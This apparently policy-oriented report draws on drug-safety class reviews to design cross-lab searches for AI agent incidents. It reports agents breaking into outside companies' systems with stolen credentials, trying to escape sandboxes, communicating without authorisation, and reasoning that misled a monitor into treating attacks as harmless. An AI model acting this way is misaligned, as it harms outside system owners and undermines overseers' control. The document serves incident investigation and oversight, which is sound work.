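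For most of the new nitrosamines, nobody had the animal data needed to set a limit. In July 2023, ten months after the deadline for testing chemical medicines, regulators introduced a method that predicts a nitrosamine's potency from its structure and assigns it a daily limit of between 18 and 1,500 nanograms. Some companies must therefore have had test results before they had a firm way to judge them. At a meeting in June 2025, regulators were still discussing whether to give some products more than three years to come under their limits (EMA, 2025).

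The EMA considers the whole effort a success, but it was judging its own work, and its retrospective gives neither a final count of medicines over the limit nor an estimate of cancers prevented. It has better evidence that nearly all companies responded, at least for centrally authorised medicines, and that the search found contaminated medicines well beyond the sartans. The EMA also managed this without the widespread shortages that people had feared after 2018.

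### When the suspicion is about how a drug works

A laboratory can test whether a tablet contains NDMA. It is harder to tell whether a drug causes suicidal thoughts, because many people have them without taking any drug, and they are more common in people with epilepsy. A case in someone taking an epilepsy drug may have nothing to do with the drug, so regulators have to compare people who take it with similar people who don't.

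The FDA reviewed epilepsy drugs as a class in 2008. It had asked the manufacturers of 11 drugs for their placebo-controlled trials, in which some patients receive a dummy treatment, and it pooled all 199 trials. According to the figures it later put in the drugs' labels, suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 0.43% of the 27,863 patients on a drug and 0.24% of the 16,029 on placebo. That is about one extra case for every 530 patients treated. Four patients on a drug killed themselves and none on placebo did, but the FDA considered these numbers too small to show an effect on suicide itself.

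No company could have seen this difference clearly in its own data. The average trial had about 140 patients on a drug, and at a rate of 0.43% most trials of that size would contain one case or none. Pooling the trials made the difference visible, but only for the group as a whole. The estimates for individual drugs were much less precise, and a couple of them showed a lower risk on the drug than on placebo. The FDA still reasoned that the risk had appeared across drugs that work in different ways and treat different conditions, so it required a warning on all epilepsy drugs, including some that may not raise the risk.

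A class review does not always confirm the suspected harm. One example is PRAC's review of GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. PRAC began examining two of these drugs, liraglutide and semaglutide, in July 2023, after Iceland's regulator reported cases of suicidal thoughts and self-injury. Within days it extended the review to other GLP-1 drugs. It expected to finish that November but asked the companies for more data. In April 2024, it concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link.

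The FDA started its own investigation in the same month as PRAC. In January 2024 it announced that it had found no link but could not rule out a small risk because data were limited, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Herald, *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026). The individual trials had recorded too few cases. FDA (2026) describes two larger analyses that followed. One pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in other psychiatric problems such as depression and anxiety.

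The other analysis used insurance claims from ten organisations in Sentinel. It compared 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started a different type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in deliberate self-harm. Using people with diabetes for both groups was sensible, because a comparison with healthy people could have confused the drug's effects with those of the disease. Claims data record only what reaches a doctor or hospital, so this analysis could test for self-harm but not for suicidal thoughts, which the trials covered.

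On January 13, 2026, the FDA asked the makers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from their labels. The labels had carried the warning since the FDA approved these products for weight loss, because of experience with older weight-loss drugs. GLP-1 products approved for diabetes had never carried it, although some contain the same active substances. The FDA had in effect grouped the drugs by what people took them for. When it tested them as a class defined by how they work, it did not find the suspected harm.

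The FDA took two and a half years to reach this answer, compared with nine months for PRAC. The extra time gave the FDA a more precise estimate and a reason to withdraw a warning, which would be hard to justify with only a few inconclusive trials.

The break-ins by AI agents are more like the nitrosamine case. Transcripts and network records can show that an agent took credentials from a real company, without any need for a control group. A claim that one lab's models are more likely to do this than another's would be more like the claim about GLP-1 drugs, because testing it would take comparable runs from several labs, and probably a large number of them.

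### What made the answers usable

In all of these reviews, a company could tell whether it was in the class. There is little room for argument over "any chemically synthesised medicine" or a list of named sartans. In the nitrosamine review, companies also had to answer the same question and, just as usefully, had to reply even if they had found nothing. The Heads of Medicines Agencies provided one form for "no risk identified" and another for "risk identified", with further forms for the test results. The response rate was 98%, so the EMA also knew which 2% had not replied.

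A common testing method was harder to achieve. Official laboratories had published tests for NDMA in sartans, but companies had to develop their own for other drugs. The EMA required a precise form of mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies molecules by their mass, because a common solvent could look like NDMA in less precise tests. It let companies choose how many batches to test, but they had to justify the number. Regulators did standardise how results were handled, sorting them into four groups: above the limit, between a tenth of the limit and the limit, below a tenth of the limit, and nitrosamines that had no limit yet. A company could not decide for itself that a finding was too minor to report, whereas Anthropic could in its wider search.

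The deadlines slipped but were still useful because they came in stages. By December 2021 the EMA knew which centrally authorised medicines needed testing, long before most of the tests were finished. Companies also had to report any immediate danger without waiting for a deadline. A single deadline for a complete answer would have left regulators with little to act on until 2022 or later.

Companies sent their answers to the EMA for medicines with an EU-wide approval and to national regulators for the rest. In 2021 regulators set up an oversight group to track compliance and keep the guidance up to date, and it had met 13 times by mid-2025. To check the companies' answers, official laboratories tested medicines from the market, inspectors reviewed parts of what companies had reported, and since 2023 a routine programme has compared its own measurements with the companies' figures.

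Companies also depended on their suppliers, because a firm that sells a tablet often buys the active substance from someone else and cannot judge the risk without knowing how the supplier makes it. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare, which certifies active substances, set a separate deadline of July 31 for evaluating them and refused to move it when the deadline for finished medicines moved, according to Citeline's *Europe Stands Firm On Nitrosamine Assessment Deadline For APIs*. A class review of AI labs would need something similar for contractors like Irregular.

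## Which AI systems form a class, and what should trigger a review?

A drug company can easily tell whether it sells a chemically synthesised medicine, but it is harder to decide which AI agents belong to the same class. Agents from different labs may share a testing contractor, a training method or a piece of software, but little else. Whoever calls for a review has to choose which shared feature matters, often before anyone knows what caused the first incident.

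### Five ways to define a class

Agents could be grouped by supplier, so that a class contains every agent that ran in the same contractor's test environment or relied on the same bought-in component. Irregular's misconfigured exercises in 2026, for example, would put agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in one class. As with a contaminated ingredient, the fault lay partly outside the companies whose products it affected. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its evaluation partner for the internet access. According to Constantin, OpenAI attributed its own case in Irregular's tests to a misunderstanding with the contractor. Membership is clear because a supplier knows its customers. But this class leaves out the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself.

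A second option is to define a class by a shared training method, and OpenAI's explanation for its agents' message board is an example. OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes rare cases in past training runs in which agents without this tool improvised their own channel. Typically, an agent left a note in shared storage as a memory aid, and another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes that the habit began as a generalisation from training with the official tool, where working with other agents was beneficial.

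The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is suggestive at best. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, rose sharply. That fits the explanation, but the model was also becoming more capable in other ways during the run. A comparison with a similar model trained without the tool would be more convincing. If OpenAI is right, the class includes every lab that trains agents to cooperate. Outsiders could not confidently list those labs, because labs rarely publish their training methods in enough detail.

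Anthropic has stronger evidence for a different shared-method class, which consists of models that learned to cheat on flawed training tasks. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and deliberately made the security flaws easy to exploit, so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This evidence is stronger because Anthropic changed the training itself and could observe the effect. However, OpenAI describes this kind of cheating as present in all current frontier models, so this class would exclude hardly any of them.

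Agents can also share the software around the model. The package server in the Hugging Face incident ran Artifactory, a JFrog product with previously unknown flaws. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the problems and check the patches. A class based on this software would include every lab whose agents could reach a copy of Artifactory, even if their models were very different. Software companies already warn customers about flaws and send them patches. A patch stops agents from using a flaw in the future, but a lab would still need a look-back to learn whether an agent had already used it.

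A class of AI systems that share a base model is probably the closest equivalent to a group of medicines with the same active substance. OpenAI applied this definition to its own models in July. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind the intrusion, and on July 25 it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family, which it had not identified earlier even though it had made every model in the class itself.

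Because the main research model was internal, this class would have included no other lab in July. For a model that anyone can download and modify, the class would include every company that had built on it. Models trained on another model's outputs are harder to classify, because they may pick up some of its behavior without containing any of its parts.

The last option is to define the class by what agents did, whatever the cause. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson groups the OpenAI agents with Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This class includes every lab whose agents could behave the same way.

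Which incidents would trigger a review depends heavily on how the trigger is worded. "Unexpected internet access" would cover the incidents in Irregular's exercises but not the UK AI Security Institute's case, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. "Unauthorised action against an outside system" would cover both.

### What each definition would have found in July

A review that looks only for the first incident's cause can miss similar harm that happened another way. Suppose a lab had responded to OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 by searching only for agents that escaped through an unknown software flaw. Judging by Anthropic's later work, it would probably have found none. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox tools (which seal a test off from other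 systems), it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. A lab could have reported such a result truthfully and still badly misled everyone, because Claude had already attacked real companies through a connection left open by mistake.

Anthropic's July search, for unexpected internet access, described the behaviour and left the cause open, so it caught these cases.

It also revealed the supplier class, which nobody could have guessed from OpenAI's disclosure. Checking only other customers' runs of Irregular's exercises was far less work than searching all their logs.

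A lab that waited for OpenAI to explain its incident would have lost five weeks. OpenAI did not publish its account of the agents' communication until August 26, and even then it said only what it believed the origin was.

### How Anthropic's account of the causes changed

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and runs its tools. On this view, the main problem was how people had set up the tests, and the models had made a fairly understandable mistake about which systems were real.

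By August 31, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security together with two faults in the models. In September it described these faults more fully as "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still believed none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, but it no longer thought the misconfiguration was enough to explain what the models did once online.

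The change came from experiments that took longer than the search. The researchers restarted models from points in the original transcripts, changed some of the evidence and watched what the models did next. With the original evidence, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's system in about 69% of restarts. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction that access was prohibited cut it to zero. Anthropic concluded that this model's behaviour depended more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the target was real.

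Mythos 5 behaved differently. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The July account had relied on the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic admitted it should have been more careful about inferring the model's beliefs from them.

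These results affect the choice of class. If the only cause was a misconfigured exercise, other labs could check only their work with Irregular, but if the models were also reckless, labs should check other kinds of work too. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, because a model could not complete these artificial tests without probing or breaking a boundary. The result is still a reason not to limit a search to one contractor's security exercises.

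By September, Anthropic had still not found a single root cause, but it had found a likely contributor. The company had trained Mythos 5 without some tasks meant to teach models to respect boundaries, for example by accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, and a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

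But biased reasoning, the suspected cause, would be a poor test of membership on its own, because it can rank a more dangerous model as less of a concern. In a related comparison, Opus 4.7 scored between 4.5 and 4.7 on the same scale, slightly worse than Mythos 5. Yet in a simulated hacking exercise modelled on the real incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7.

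### Searching by behaviour first

When labs decide whether to search, they usually know what happened but are guessing about why, so a definition based on behaviour uses what they know. It is also easier to correct, because labs can sort the cases by cause afterwards, whereas they would have to restart a search for the wrong cause. Drug regulators had this problem in their nitrosamine review, because ranitidine was contaminated by a different route from the sartans.

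The definition should rest more on actions and network records than on the model's explanation of itself. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A definition such as "the agent knowingly attacked a real company" would also depend too much on the model's own account, and each lab could dispute what its model knew. "The agent gained access to a system outside the test environment without the owner's permission" is much easier to apply.

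A search for internet access alone produces millions of false positives, because most agents that reach the internet are doing what somebody asked them to do. Labs can reduce the number by starting with the settings where internet access would be most out of place, such as tests that were supposed to be offline.

Once labs have the first cases, they can narrow the search by cause. A supplier can contact its customers, a software company can name the affected versions, and labs that used a suspect training method can check whether the behaviour grew during training. Sometimes the cause is clear from the start. If JFrog found that one version of its software let agents out, labs should begin with the runs that could reach that version. The case for starting with behaviour is strong only when the cause is in doubt, as it was for most of the summer of 2026.

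### What should trigger a search

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began working out which behaviours its staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level of severity. OpenAI says these behaviours include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls. These rules apply only within OpenAI. Severity alone is not enough to trigger a review at other labs, because a serious incident may have a cause peculiar to the lab where it happened. Four criteria for a wider review seem sensible.

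The severity of an incident should reflect both the harm it caused and the harm it could easily have caused. For example, an agent that escapes a test environment and then does nothing has still shown this ability.

A review should also require a plausible shared cause, but not proof of one at this stage. European regulators don't require proof either when they extend a drug signal to a whole class. It should be enough that other labs use similar agents in similar settings and that nobody has found a reason the problem would be confined to the first lab.

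Another consideration is how likely other labs are to have missed the same event. In July this was likely, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been monitoring all of its evaluations. The new live monitors at both companies should make a miss less likely in future runs, but they don't cover logs recorded before the monitors were introduced.

Finally, the effort a search takes depends on how many transcripts a quick first pass can rule out. Anthropic's widest search was practical because a first pass for simple signs, such as web addresses, ruled out most of the transcripts. A search for something subtler, such as an agent quietly doing worse work than it could, would have no such first pass.

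The first three criteria determine the expected benefit of a search, which labs can compare with its cost. The following example and its figures are invented. A lab discloses that an agent doing a coding task found a stranger's password and used it to enter that person's cloud account. Five other labs run similar agents. Finding a similar case at any of them would prevent $20 million of harm on average, because the lab could warn the victim and fix the fault before it caused another break-in.

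Each lab can run a full search or a quick one. A full search costs $400,000 in staff time and computing and would find 70% of such cases. A quick search, limited to runs in which an agent logged in to an outside service, costs $60,000 and would find 50%. The expected benefit is the chance that the lab has an unnoticed case, multiplied by the share of cases the search would find and by the harm prevented. If that chance is 10%, the expected benefit of the full search is 0.10 × 0.70 × $20 million, or $1.4 million.

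| Chance of an unnoticed case at the lab | Quick search: expected benefit minus cost | Full search: expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 − $60,000 = $940,000 | $1,400,000 − $400,000 = $1,000,000 |
| 2% | $200,000 − $60,000 = $140,000 | $280,000 − $400,000 = −$120,000 |

If the chance of a case is 10%, both searches are worth doing, and the full one is only slightly better. If the chance is 2%, only the quick search is worth doing. With these figures, a quick search is worth doing once the chance exceeds 0.6%, but the full search becomes the better choice only above 8.5%.

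The labs' chances of having a case are also linked. If all five start at 2% and a quick search at one finds a case, the other four should raise their estimates, perhaps by enough to justify full searches. Something similar happened in July, when Anthropic's findings made it much more likely that Irregular's other customers had cases too.

The $20 million is the least reliable figure, since nobody has good data on what such incidents cost, and halving it would double all these thresholds. The calculation also counts benefits to everyone, but the lab pays for the search while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. A lab that counted only its own gains would therefore search less often than it should.

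### Too many alarms, or too few

Frequent triggers could exhaust the people who handle them, and Anthropic has already had a similar problem. It used automated checks to find flawed training tasks, but people had to judge the results, and by the spring of 2026 it was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production training tasks for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those tasks for problems. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Look-backs would need some of the same kinds of experts.

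False alarms can also halt work. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is reasonable when an agent may be attacking someone. A look-back concerns past events, so it can usually wait until the right people are free, unless a victim may still be exposed.

The break-even figures in the invented example leave out this fatigue. If a quick search had a 0.6% chance of finding anything, staff would stop reading the results carefully after a few dozen empty searches. The threshold used in practice should therefore be higher than the break-even figures, particularly for searches that need a lot of human judgment.

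A high threshold can delay a review. When one of OpenAI's teams saw the first signs in May, nobody knew of any harm to an outside company, so a rule that required such harm would not have triggered a review until July. If other labs had searched for unexpected internet access in June, they might have found at least two of Anthropic's four incidents, from January and April, and Google's three from May. A search for agents leaving each other messages would have been less useful for finding those cases, since Anthropic found no attempt at coordination in any of its four.

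Two thresholds would deal with most of this. After an early warning sign, even one without a victim, a lab would send the others a short notice, and they would run a quick automated search, with people reading only the strongest results. A serious incident, or a case found by one of the quick searches, would prompt a full search with a deadline. Labs could collect the less urgent notices and run the quick searches for them together, perhaps once a month. In May, though, even the lower threshold would have depended on OpenAI's team passing on what it had seen.

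## What would labs have to record and keep?

Labs can compare the results of their look-backs only if every lab has recorded the facts needed to recognise the event and count it the same way. Drug companies and regulators have spent more than twenty years agreeing on standards for this. AI has partial equivalents, mostly written for other purposes.

### What a drug report must contain

Many of the common rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), a report needs at least four things before a company can submit it to a regulator:

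1. a suspected side effect, or another reportable observation such as an overdose
2. a suspected medicine
3. an identifiable patient
4. an identifiable reporter

A patient or reporter is "identifiable" as long as there is enough information to show that a real person exists. The patient's age or initials are enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous. A message saying that twenty patients fell ill doesn't count as even one case until somebody can connect the illness to a particular patient.

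This standard is easy to meet and does not require proof that the drug caused the reaction. Requiring a patient and a reporter helps companies confirm that a case is real, follow it up and avoid counting it twice. Duplicates are common because a patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, or several companies may report a case from the same journal article. AI labs already face this problem, since two or three of Irregular's customers may have counted the same victim.

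Drug companies must also keep the reporter's words and record their own interpretation separately. This would be a good rule for labs. Anthropic was able to correct its July account of what Mythos 5 believed because it still had the model's original reasoning.

Companies send the reports in an electronic format, E2B(R3), which has set fields for details of the patient, the reaction, the drug and any test results. It also has fields for other ID numbers assigned to the same case, so that regulators can link duplicates. The format has been mandatory for reports to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, since June 30, 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance*.

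Another part of the ICH guideline fits look-backs even better, and a lab could use it almost unchanged. It lists what a company should write down when it plans to search a body of data, such as social media posts about its products: the purpose, the sources, the data it will review and how far back they go, the method, and what it will do with any cases it finds.

### A shared vocabulary

Patients and doctors describe the same symptom in many ways, so drug companies translate each description into a term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). The dictionary has five levels. In an example from Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, "queasy" becomes the preferred term "Nausea", which belongs to "Nausea and vomiting symptoms", then to "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", and finally to "Gastrointestinal disorders", one of 27 classes at the top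 level.

A search for a single term would miss patients whose doctors had recorded a related symptom or a test result instead. MedDRA therefore includes standard search groupings, which are lists of terms that may all point to the same condition. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) explains that some groupings let the searcher choose between a narrow search and a broad one. The broad search finds more true cases but also more false ones.

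The dictionary's maintainers normally update it twice a year, which was too slow for COVID-19. The March 2020 version had no terms for the disease, so they added 68 in a special release that April and a standard search grouping in September. Everyone who exchanges reports also has to coordinate the switch to a new version (Danish Medicines Agency, *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade*, 2007).

AI labs have no comparable vocabulary for what agents do. OpenAI has written about "unauthorised communication" and Anthropic about "recklessness", but another lab could not be sure which of its runs those terms would cover. New kinds of behaviour also appear quickly, so any list would need frequent updates. Labs that keep full transcripts can apply a new term to old runs, which a regulator with a two-line report from ten years ago often cannot do. A lab that kept only the labels from its monitoring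 software would lose this advantage.

### Sending the question to the data

The FDA's Sentinel network is a better model for searching records than case reports, which help only once somebody has noticed a case. Each organisation in the network, or "data partner", copies its health records into a shared structure called a common data model, so that a prescription appears in the same place and under the same name in every partner's data.

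Sentinel checks data in three stages before anyone uses them, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. A program first looks for missing values or tables, then for contradictions between tables. Finally, staff at Sentinel's operations centre compare the new data with the partner's previous delivery and ask about anything odd.

The FDA can then send out a distributed query, a search that each data holder runs on its own records, returning only the results. HDRN Canada (2024), a Canadian health-data network, breaks the process into six steps:

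1. A user submits a question to the network.
2. The partners retrieve a standard program that will answer it.
3. Each partner reviews the program and runs it on its own data.
4. The program produces the results.
5. Each partner reviews the results and returns them securely.
6. The operations centre combines them and sends them to the user.

Partners normally return totals. They provide information about individual patients only when a question requires it, and only after removing names and other direct identifiers, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. The operations centre usually does not tell the FDA which partner a result came from. This anonymity would be hard to copy in AI, because there are only a handful of large labs and people could often guess which one a result came from.

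Many researchers use another common data model, from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP). The network built around it covers more than 331 data sources in 34 countries, with 2.1 billion patient records, according to *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*. The network has created shared vocabularies for its members, whereas Sentinel relies on the medical codes that hospitals and insurers already use. *Feasibility and utility of applications of the common data model* (2015) found that converting six databases lost little detail. All six were in use within one organisation, so competing labs would probably find conversion harder.

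Distributed queries would suit labs because transcripts can contain trade secrets, customers' files and descriptions of security flaws, which no lab would hand to a competitor. Labs could set up such a network without a new law. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* describes how the FDA built Sentinel through contracts and persuasion but required every participant to use the common format.

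Agent transcripts would be harder to review than medical insurance claims. Claims consist mostly of codes, which a program can count, but transcripts are largely free text. A person or another AI model would have to read the passages that a program flags, and every lab would need the same instructions for judging them.

### What the AI formats cover

Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed account of what developers should record. In their framework, an incident report gives the exact version of the model and the system around it, basic information about the agent's tools, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers keep much more in case investigators ask for it:

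- every input and output of the model and of the software around it, including the model's reasoning, with times and identifiers
- a history of changes to the model, its training and the surrounding software
- what the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access to the tool, and the tool's state before and after

The framework was designed to explain incidents that somebody already knows about. Explaining them does not require a denominator, but comparing the results of look-backs does. The framework also covers how an agent gained access to a tool, for example with a user's password or an account it created itself, but it does not call for a list of the outside systems the agent was allowed to reach. Without that list, a searcher can see that an agent visited a website but may not be able to tell whether the visit was allowed. The framework also does not call for network records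 kept separately from the agent's own logs.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation, comes closest to a common data model. Its conventions for generative AI call for a separate record of each call to a model or a tool. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the type of operation, the model's provider and, where available, a conversation identifier. The identifier helps searchers reconstruct a run.

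By default, though, these records leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. The tool's name is a recommended field, but developers have to switch on the fields for what the agent sent to the tool and what came back. With the default settings, a log might show that an agent used a browser at 2:14 p.m. but not which site it visited. In a record of a model call, the server address field gives the address of the AI service, not the site.

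OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for the agent's version and the tools available to it, but none for the systems the agent was authorised to reach. A lab could still use the format if it switched on the optional content and added the permitted systems and matching network records. OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping a reference to it in the main record. A lab could then let many staff search the basic facts while only a few read the transcripts.

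The OECD's framework is for governments comparing incidents across countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 possible criteria and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. According to an OECD summary, the mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, and the connection between the AI system and the incident. Labs could use this form to report what a look-back had found, but it would not help them much with the search itself, because they can only record an event's severity after finding the event.

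### Why an inventory comes first

A lab cannot search logs it does not know it has. Even perfect detection software would not have found Anthropic's January incident during the July search, because that search did not include the relevant transcripts.

An inventory would list every place where the lab stores agent logs, including logs that contractors hold. For each place, it would give the dates covered, the models, the number and purpose of the runs, the fields in the logs and when the lab will delete the logs. The lab should make this list before any incident, because people in a hurry will search only the logs they already know about.

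Labs should also check the inventory against records other than the logs. A lab could compare the number of transcripts with the number of jobs its computers ran, which it probably knows from its scheduling or billing records. If the computers ran 50,000 evaluation jobs in March and the inventory lists 42,000 transcripts, someone should look for the other 8,000. Sentinel does a similar check when it compares each partner's delivery with the previous one.

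Agents may also try to alter their own records, so it is important to keep independent network records that they cannot reach.

### How long to keep the logs

In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days by default but could keep it for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that a company keep full logs for an initial period and extend that period if an incident needs more investigation. This works for incidents that people notice, but a look-back is meant to find events that nobody noticed at the time, so nobody would have had a reason to keep those logs longer.

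They also suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. This is much better for look-backs. Labs could do this for security tests, runs with internet access and agents that hold passwords.

The 2026 cases give a rough idea of how long labs should keep logs. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January, about seven months earlier, and in July it found one from April. Deleting those logs after 30 days would have erased the evidence of both before anyone looked. Deleting them after six months would have erased the January case, while keeping them for a year would have been enough for every case that labs disclosed that summer. The true delays may be longer, though, because nobody can find a case in deleted logs. Keeping logs of high-risk internal runs for two years seems a reasonable starting point.

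Storage is probably not the main obstacle for internal logs. At an assumed average of one megabyte each, the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would take up 481 terabytes, which is manageable for a company that trains large AI models. Full network records could take more space, but a list of connections with their times and destinations would be enough for most searches.

A lab should also stop deleting relevant logs as soon as a trigger arrives, before deciding whether to search them. This is a small burden and gives people time to write a good case definition. After a search, the lab should keep the data it used so that somebody can repeat the work. Under Sentinel's rules, partners retain the data behind an analysis, and the operations centre keeps the results for at least three years after the project ends.

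According to Ezell and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document matters such as the model's architecture, training methods and evaluation results. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents. These duties differ from a duty to keep transcripts, because a developer could document an evaluation thoroughly by recording its method and scores, and then delete the runs.

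A 2025 draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act committed developers to reporting the chain of events behind a serious incident, but only "as far as it is reconstructable". Without logs, developers may be able to reconstruct little of it. A retention rule meant to support look-backs should explicitly cover internal training and evaluation runs, including those of models a company never plans to release.

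### Customers' conversations

Logs of internal runs are easier to keep because most of their content comes from the lab itself. Customers' runs may contain medical questions, legal documents or a company's unpublished code. Ezell and colleagues note that privacy laws and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs or sharing them with investigators. The law on AI incident data is also unclear, which gives companies a reason to document less.

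When a customer has a no-storage agreement, the lab has nothing to search except any data the law requires it to keep. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict eligibility rules for these agreements could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. But the rules screen customers, and a trustworthy customer may still be using an untrustworthy agent.

If the lab has no logs, the customer might have them. A large company that runs agents on its own computers could act as another data partner, run the query itself and return a total. Many small customers would not have the staff to do this. The lab should then report how many customer runs it could not search, if it knows the number, so that nobody assumes those runs contained no cases.

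Where the lab has customers' logs, it can limit how much anyone reads. A program could first check only the agents' connections to outside systems, and a reviewer would open a conversation only if a connection looked suspicious. The lab would send totals to others, as Sentinel's partners do. Removing names is harder than in medicine, because a patient's name is usually in its own field, while a user's name may appear anywhere in an agent's transcript, including inside a file the agent opened. The lab would do well to search internal runs first, and customers' conversations only if the trigger gives a reason to.

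### A worked example

In this invented example, a lab has reported that one of its agents broke into a stranger's computer during a test. A coordinating body asks three other labs to search for the same kind of event from January to June. The body calls the event "agent reached an outside system it was not authorised to use" and defines it in writing.

A run is a case if it meets both of these conditions:

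1. Something the agent did caused a connection to a system that neither the lab nor its contractor ran, and the system answered.
2. The lab had not permitted the run to use that system, or the system's owner had not permitted what the agent did there.

The second condition covers two situations. If an agent in an offline test reads a public website, it has broken the lab's rules, though the website's owner probably doesn't mind. If an agent with full internet access logs in with a stolen password, it has broken the owner's rules, even though the lab let it go online. The UK AI Security Institute's case was the second kind.

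The coordinating body also separates cases by what the agent did. It calls a case a "contact" if the agent did only what any visitor could do, and an "intrusion" if the agent used someone's credentials, ran code on the system, changed something or took private data. Labs can then run a narrow search for intrusions or a broad one for both, much as with a MedDRA grouping.

Under the instructions, a run can be a case whether or not the agent believed the system was real. A software update that the machine started by itself is not a case. If a firewall blocked the connection, the lab counts the attempt separately as a near miss. If a record is missing and the reviewers cannot decide, they mark the run "undetermined" instead of dropping it.

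To apply the definition, each lab needs these fields:

| Field | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier, start and end times | Job scheduler | Counting runs and joining records |
| Model version, purpose of the run, contractor | Job scheduler and inventory | Comparing groups of runs |
| Systems the run was permitted to use | Settings saved when the run began | Checking the lab's permission |
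| Each tool call, in full, with its result | Transcript | Showing what the agent did |
| Destination and time of each connection, and whether the system answered | Network records | Showing what the agent reached |
| Systems that the lab and its contractors run | Lab's own list | Excluding the lab's own systems |
| Credentials used and where the agent got them | Transcript and network records | Telling a contact from an intrusion |
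| Any permission from the system's owner | Contracts and staff | Checking the owner's permission |

When a run begins, the lab has to save the list of systems the agent is allowed to reach. If people write the list afterwards, they may be tempted to decide that whatever the agent reached was allowed.

Each lab copies its records into these fields and runs the checks. At Lab A, 10,000 transcripts contain web requests with no matching network records, so the lab sets those runs aside. Lab B finds that 400,000 of its runs have no list of permitted systems. Without the lists, it can't search those runs for contacts, but it can still search them for intrusions, which depend on the owner's permission. Lab C has far fewer transcripts than it listed in its last inventory because it deletes most logs after 30 days.

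The labs then run the same program, read the runs that it flags and return these totals:

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from January to June | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Runs searched for intrusions | 190,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Runs searched for contacts | 190,000 | 600,000 | 50,000 |
| Runs with an intrusion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs with a contact only | 38 | 60 | 5 |
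| Undetermined runs | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Lab C reports no intrusions but searched only a sixth of its runs. If its agents caused intrusions as often as Lab A's, about one run in 95,000, it would expect to find only about half a case in the 50,000 runs that remain. These figures also assume that the program and the reviewers caught every case, though no real search is certain to.

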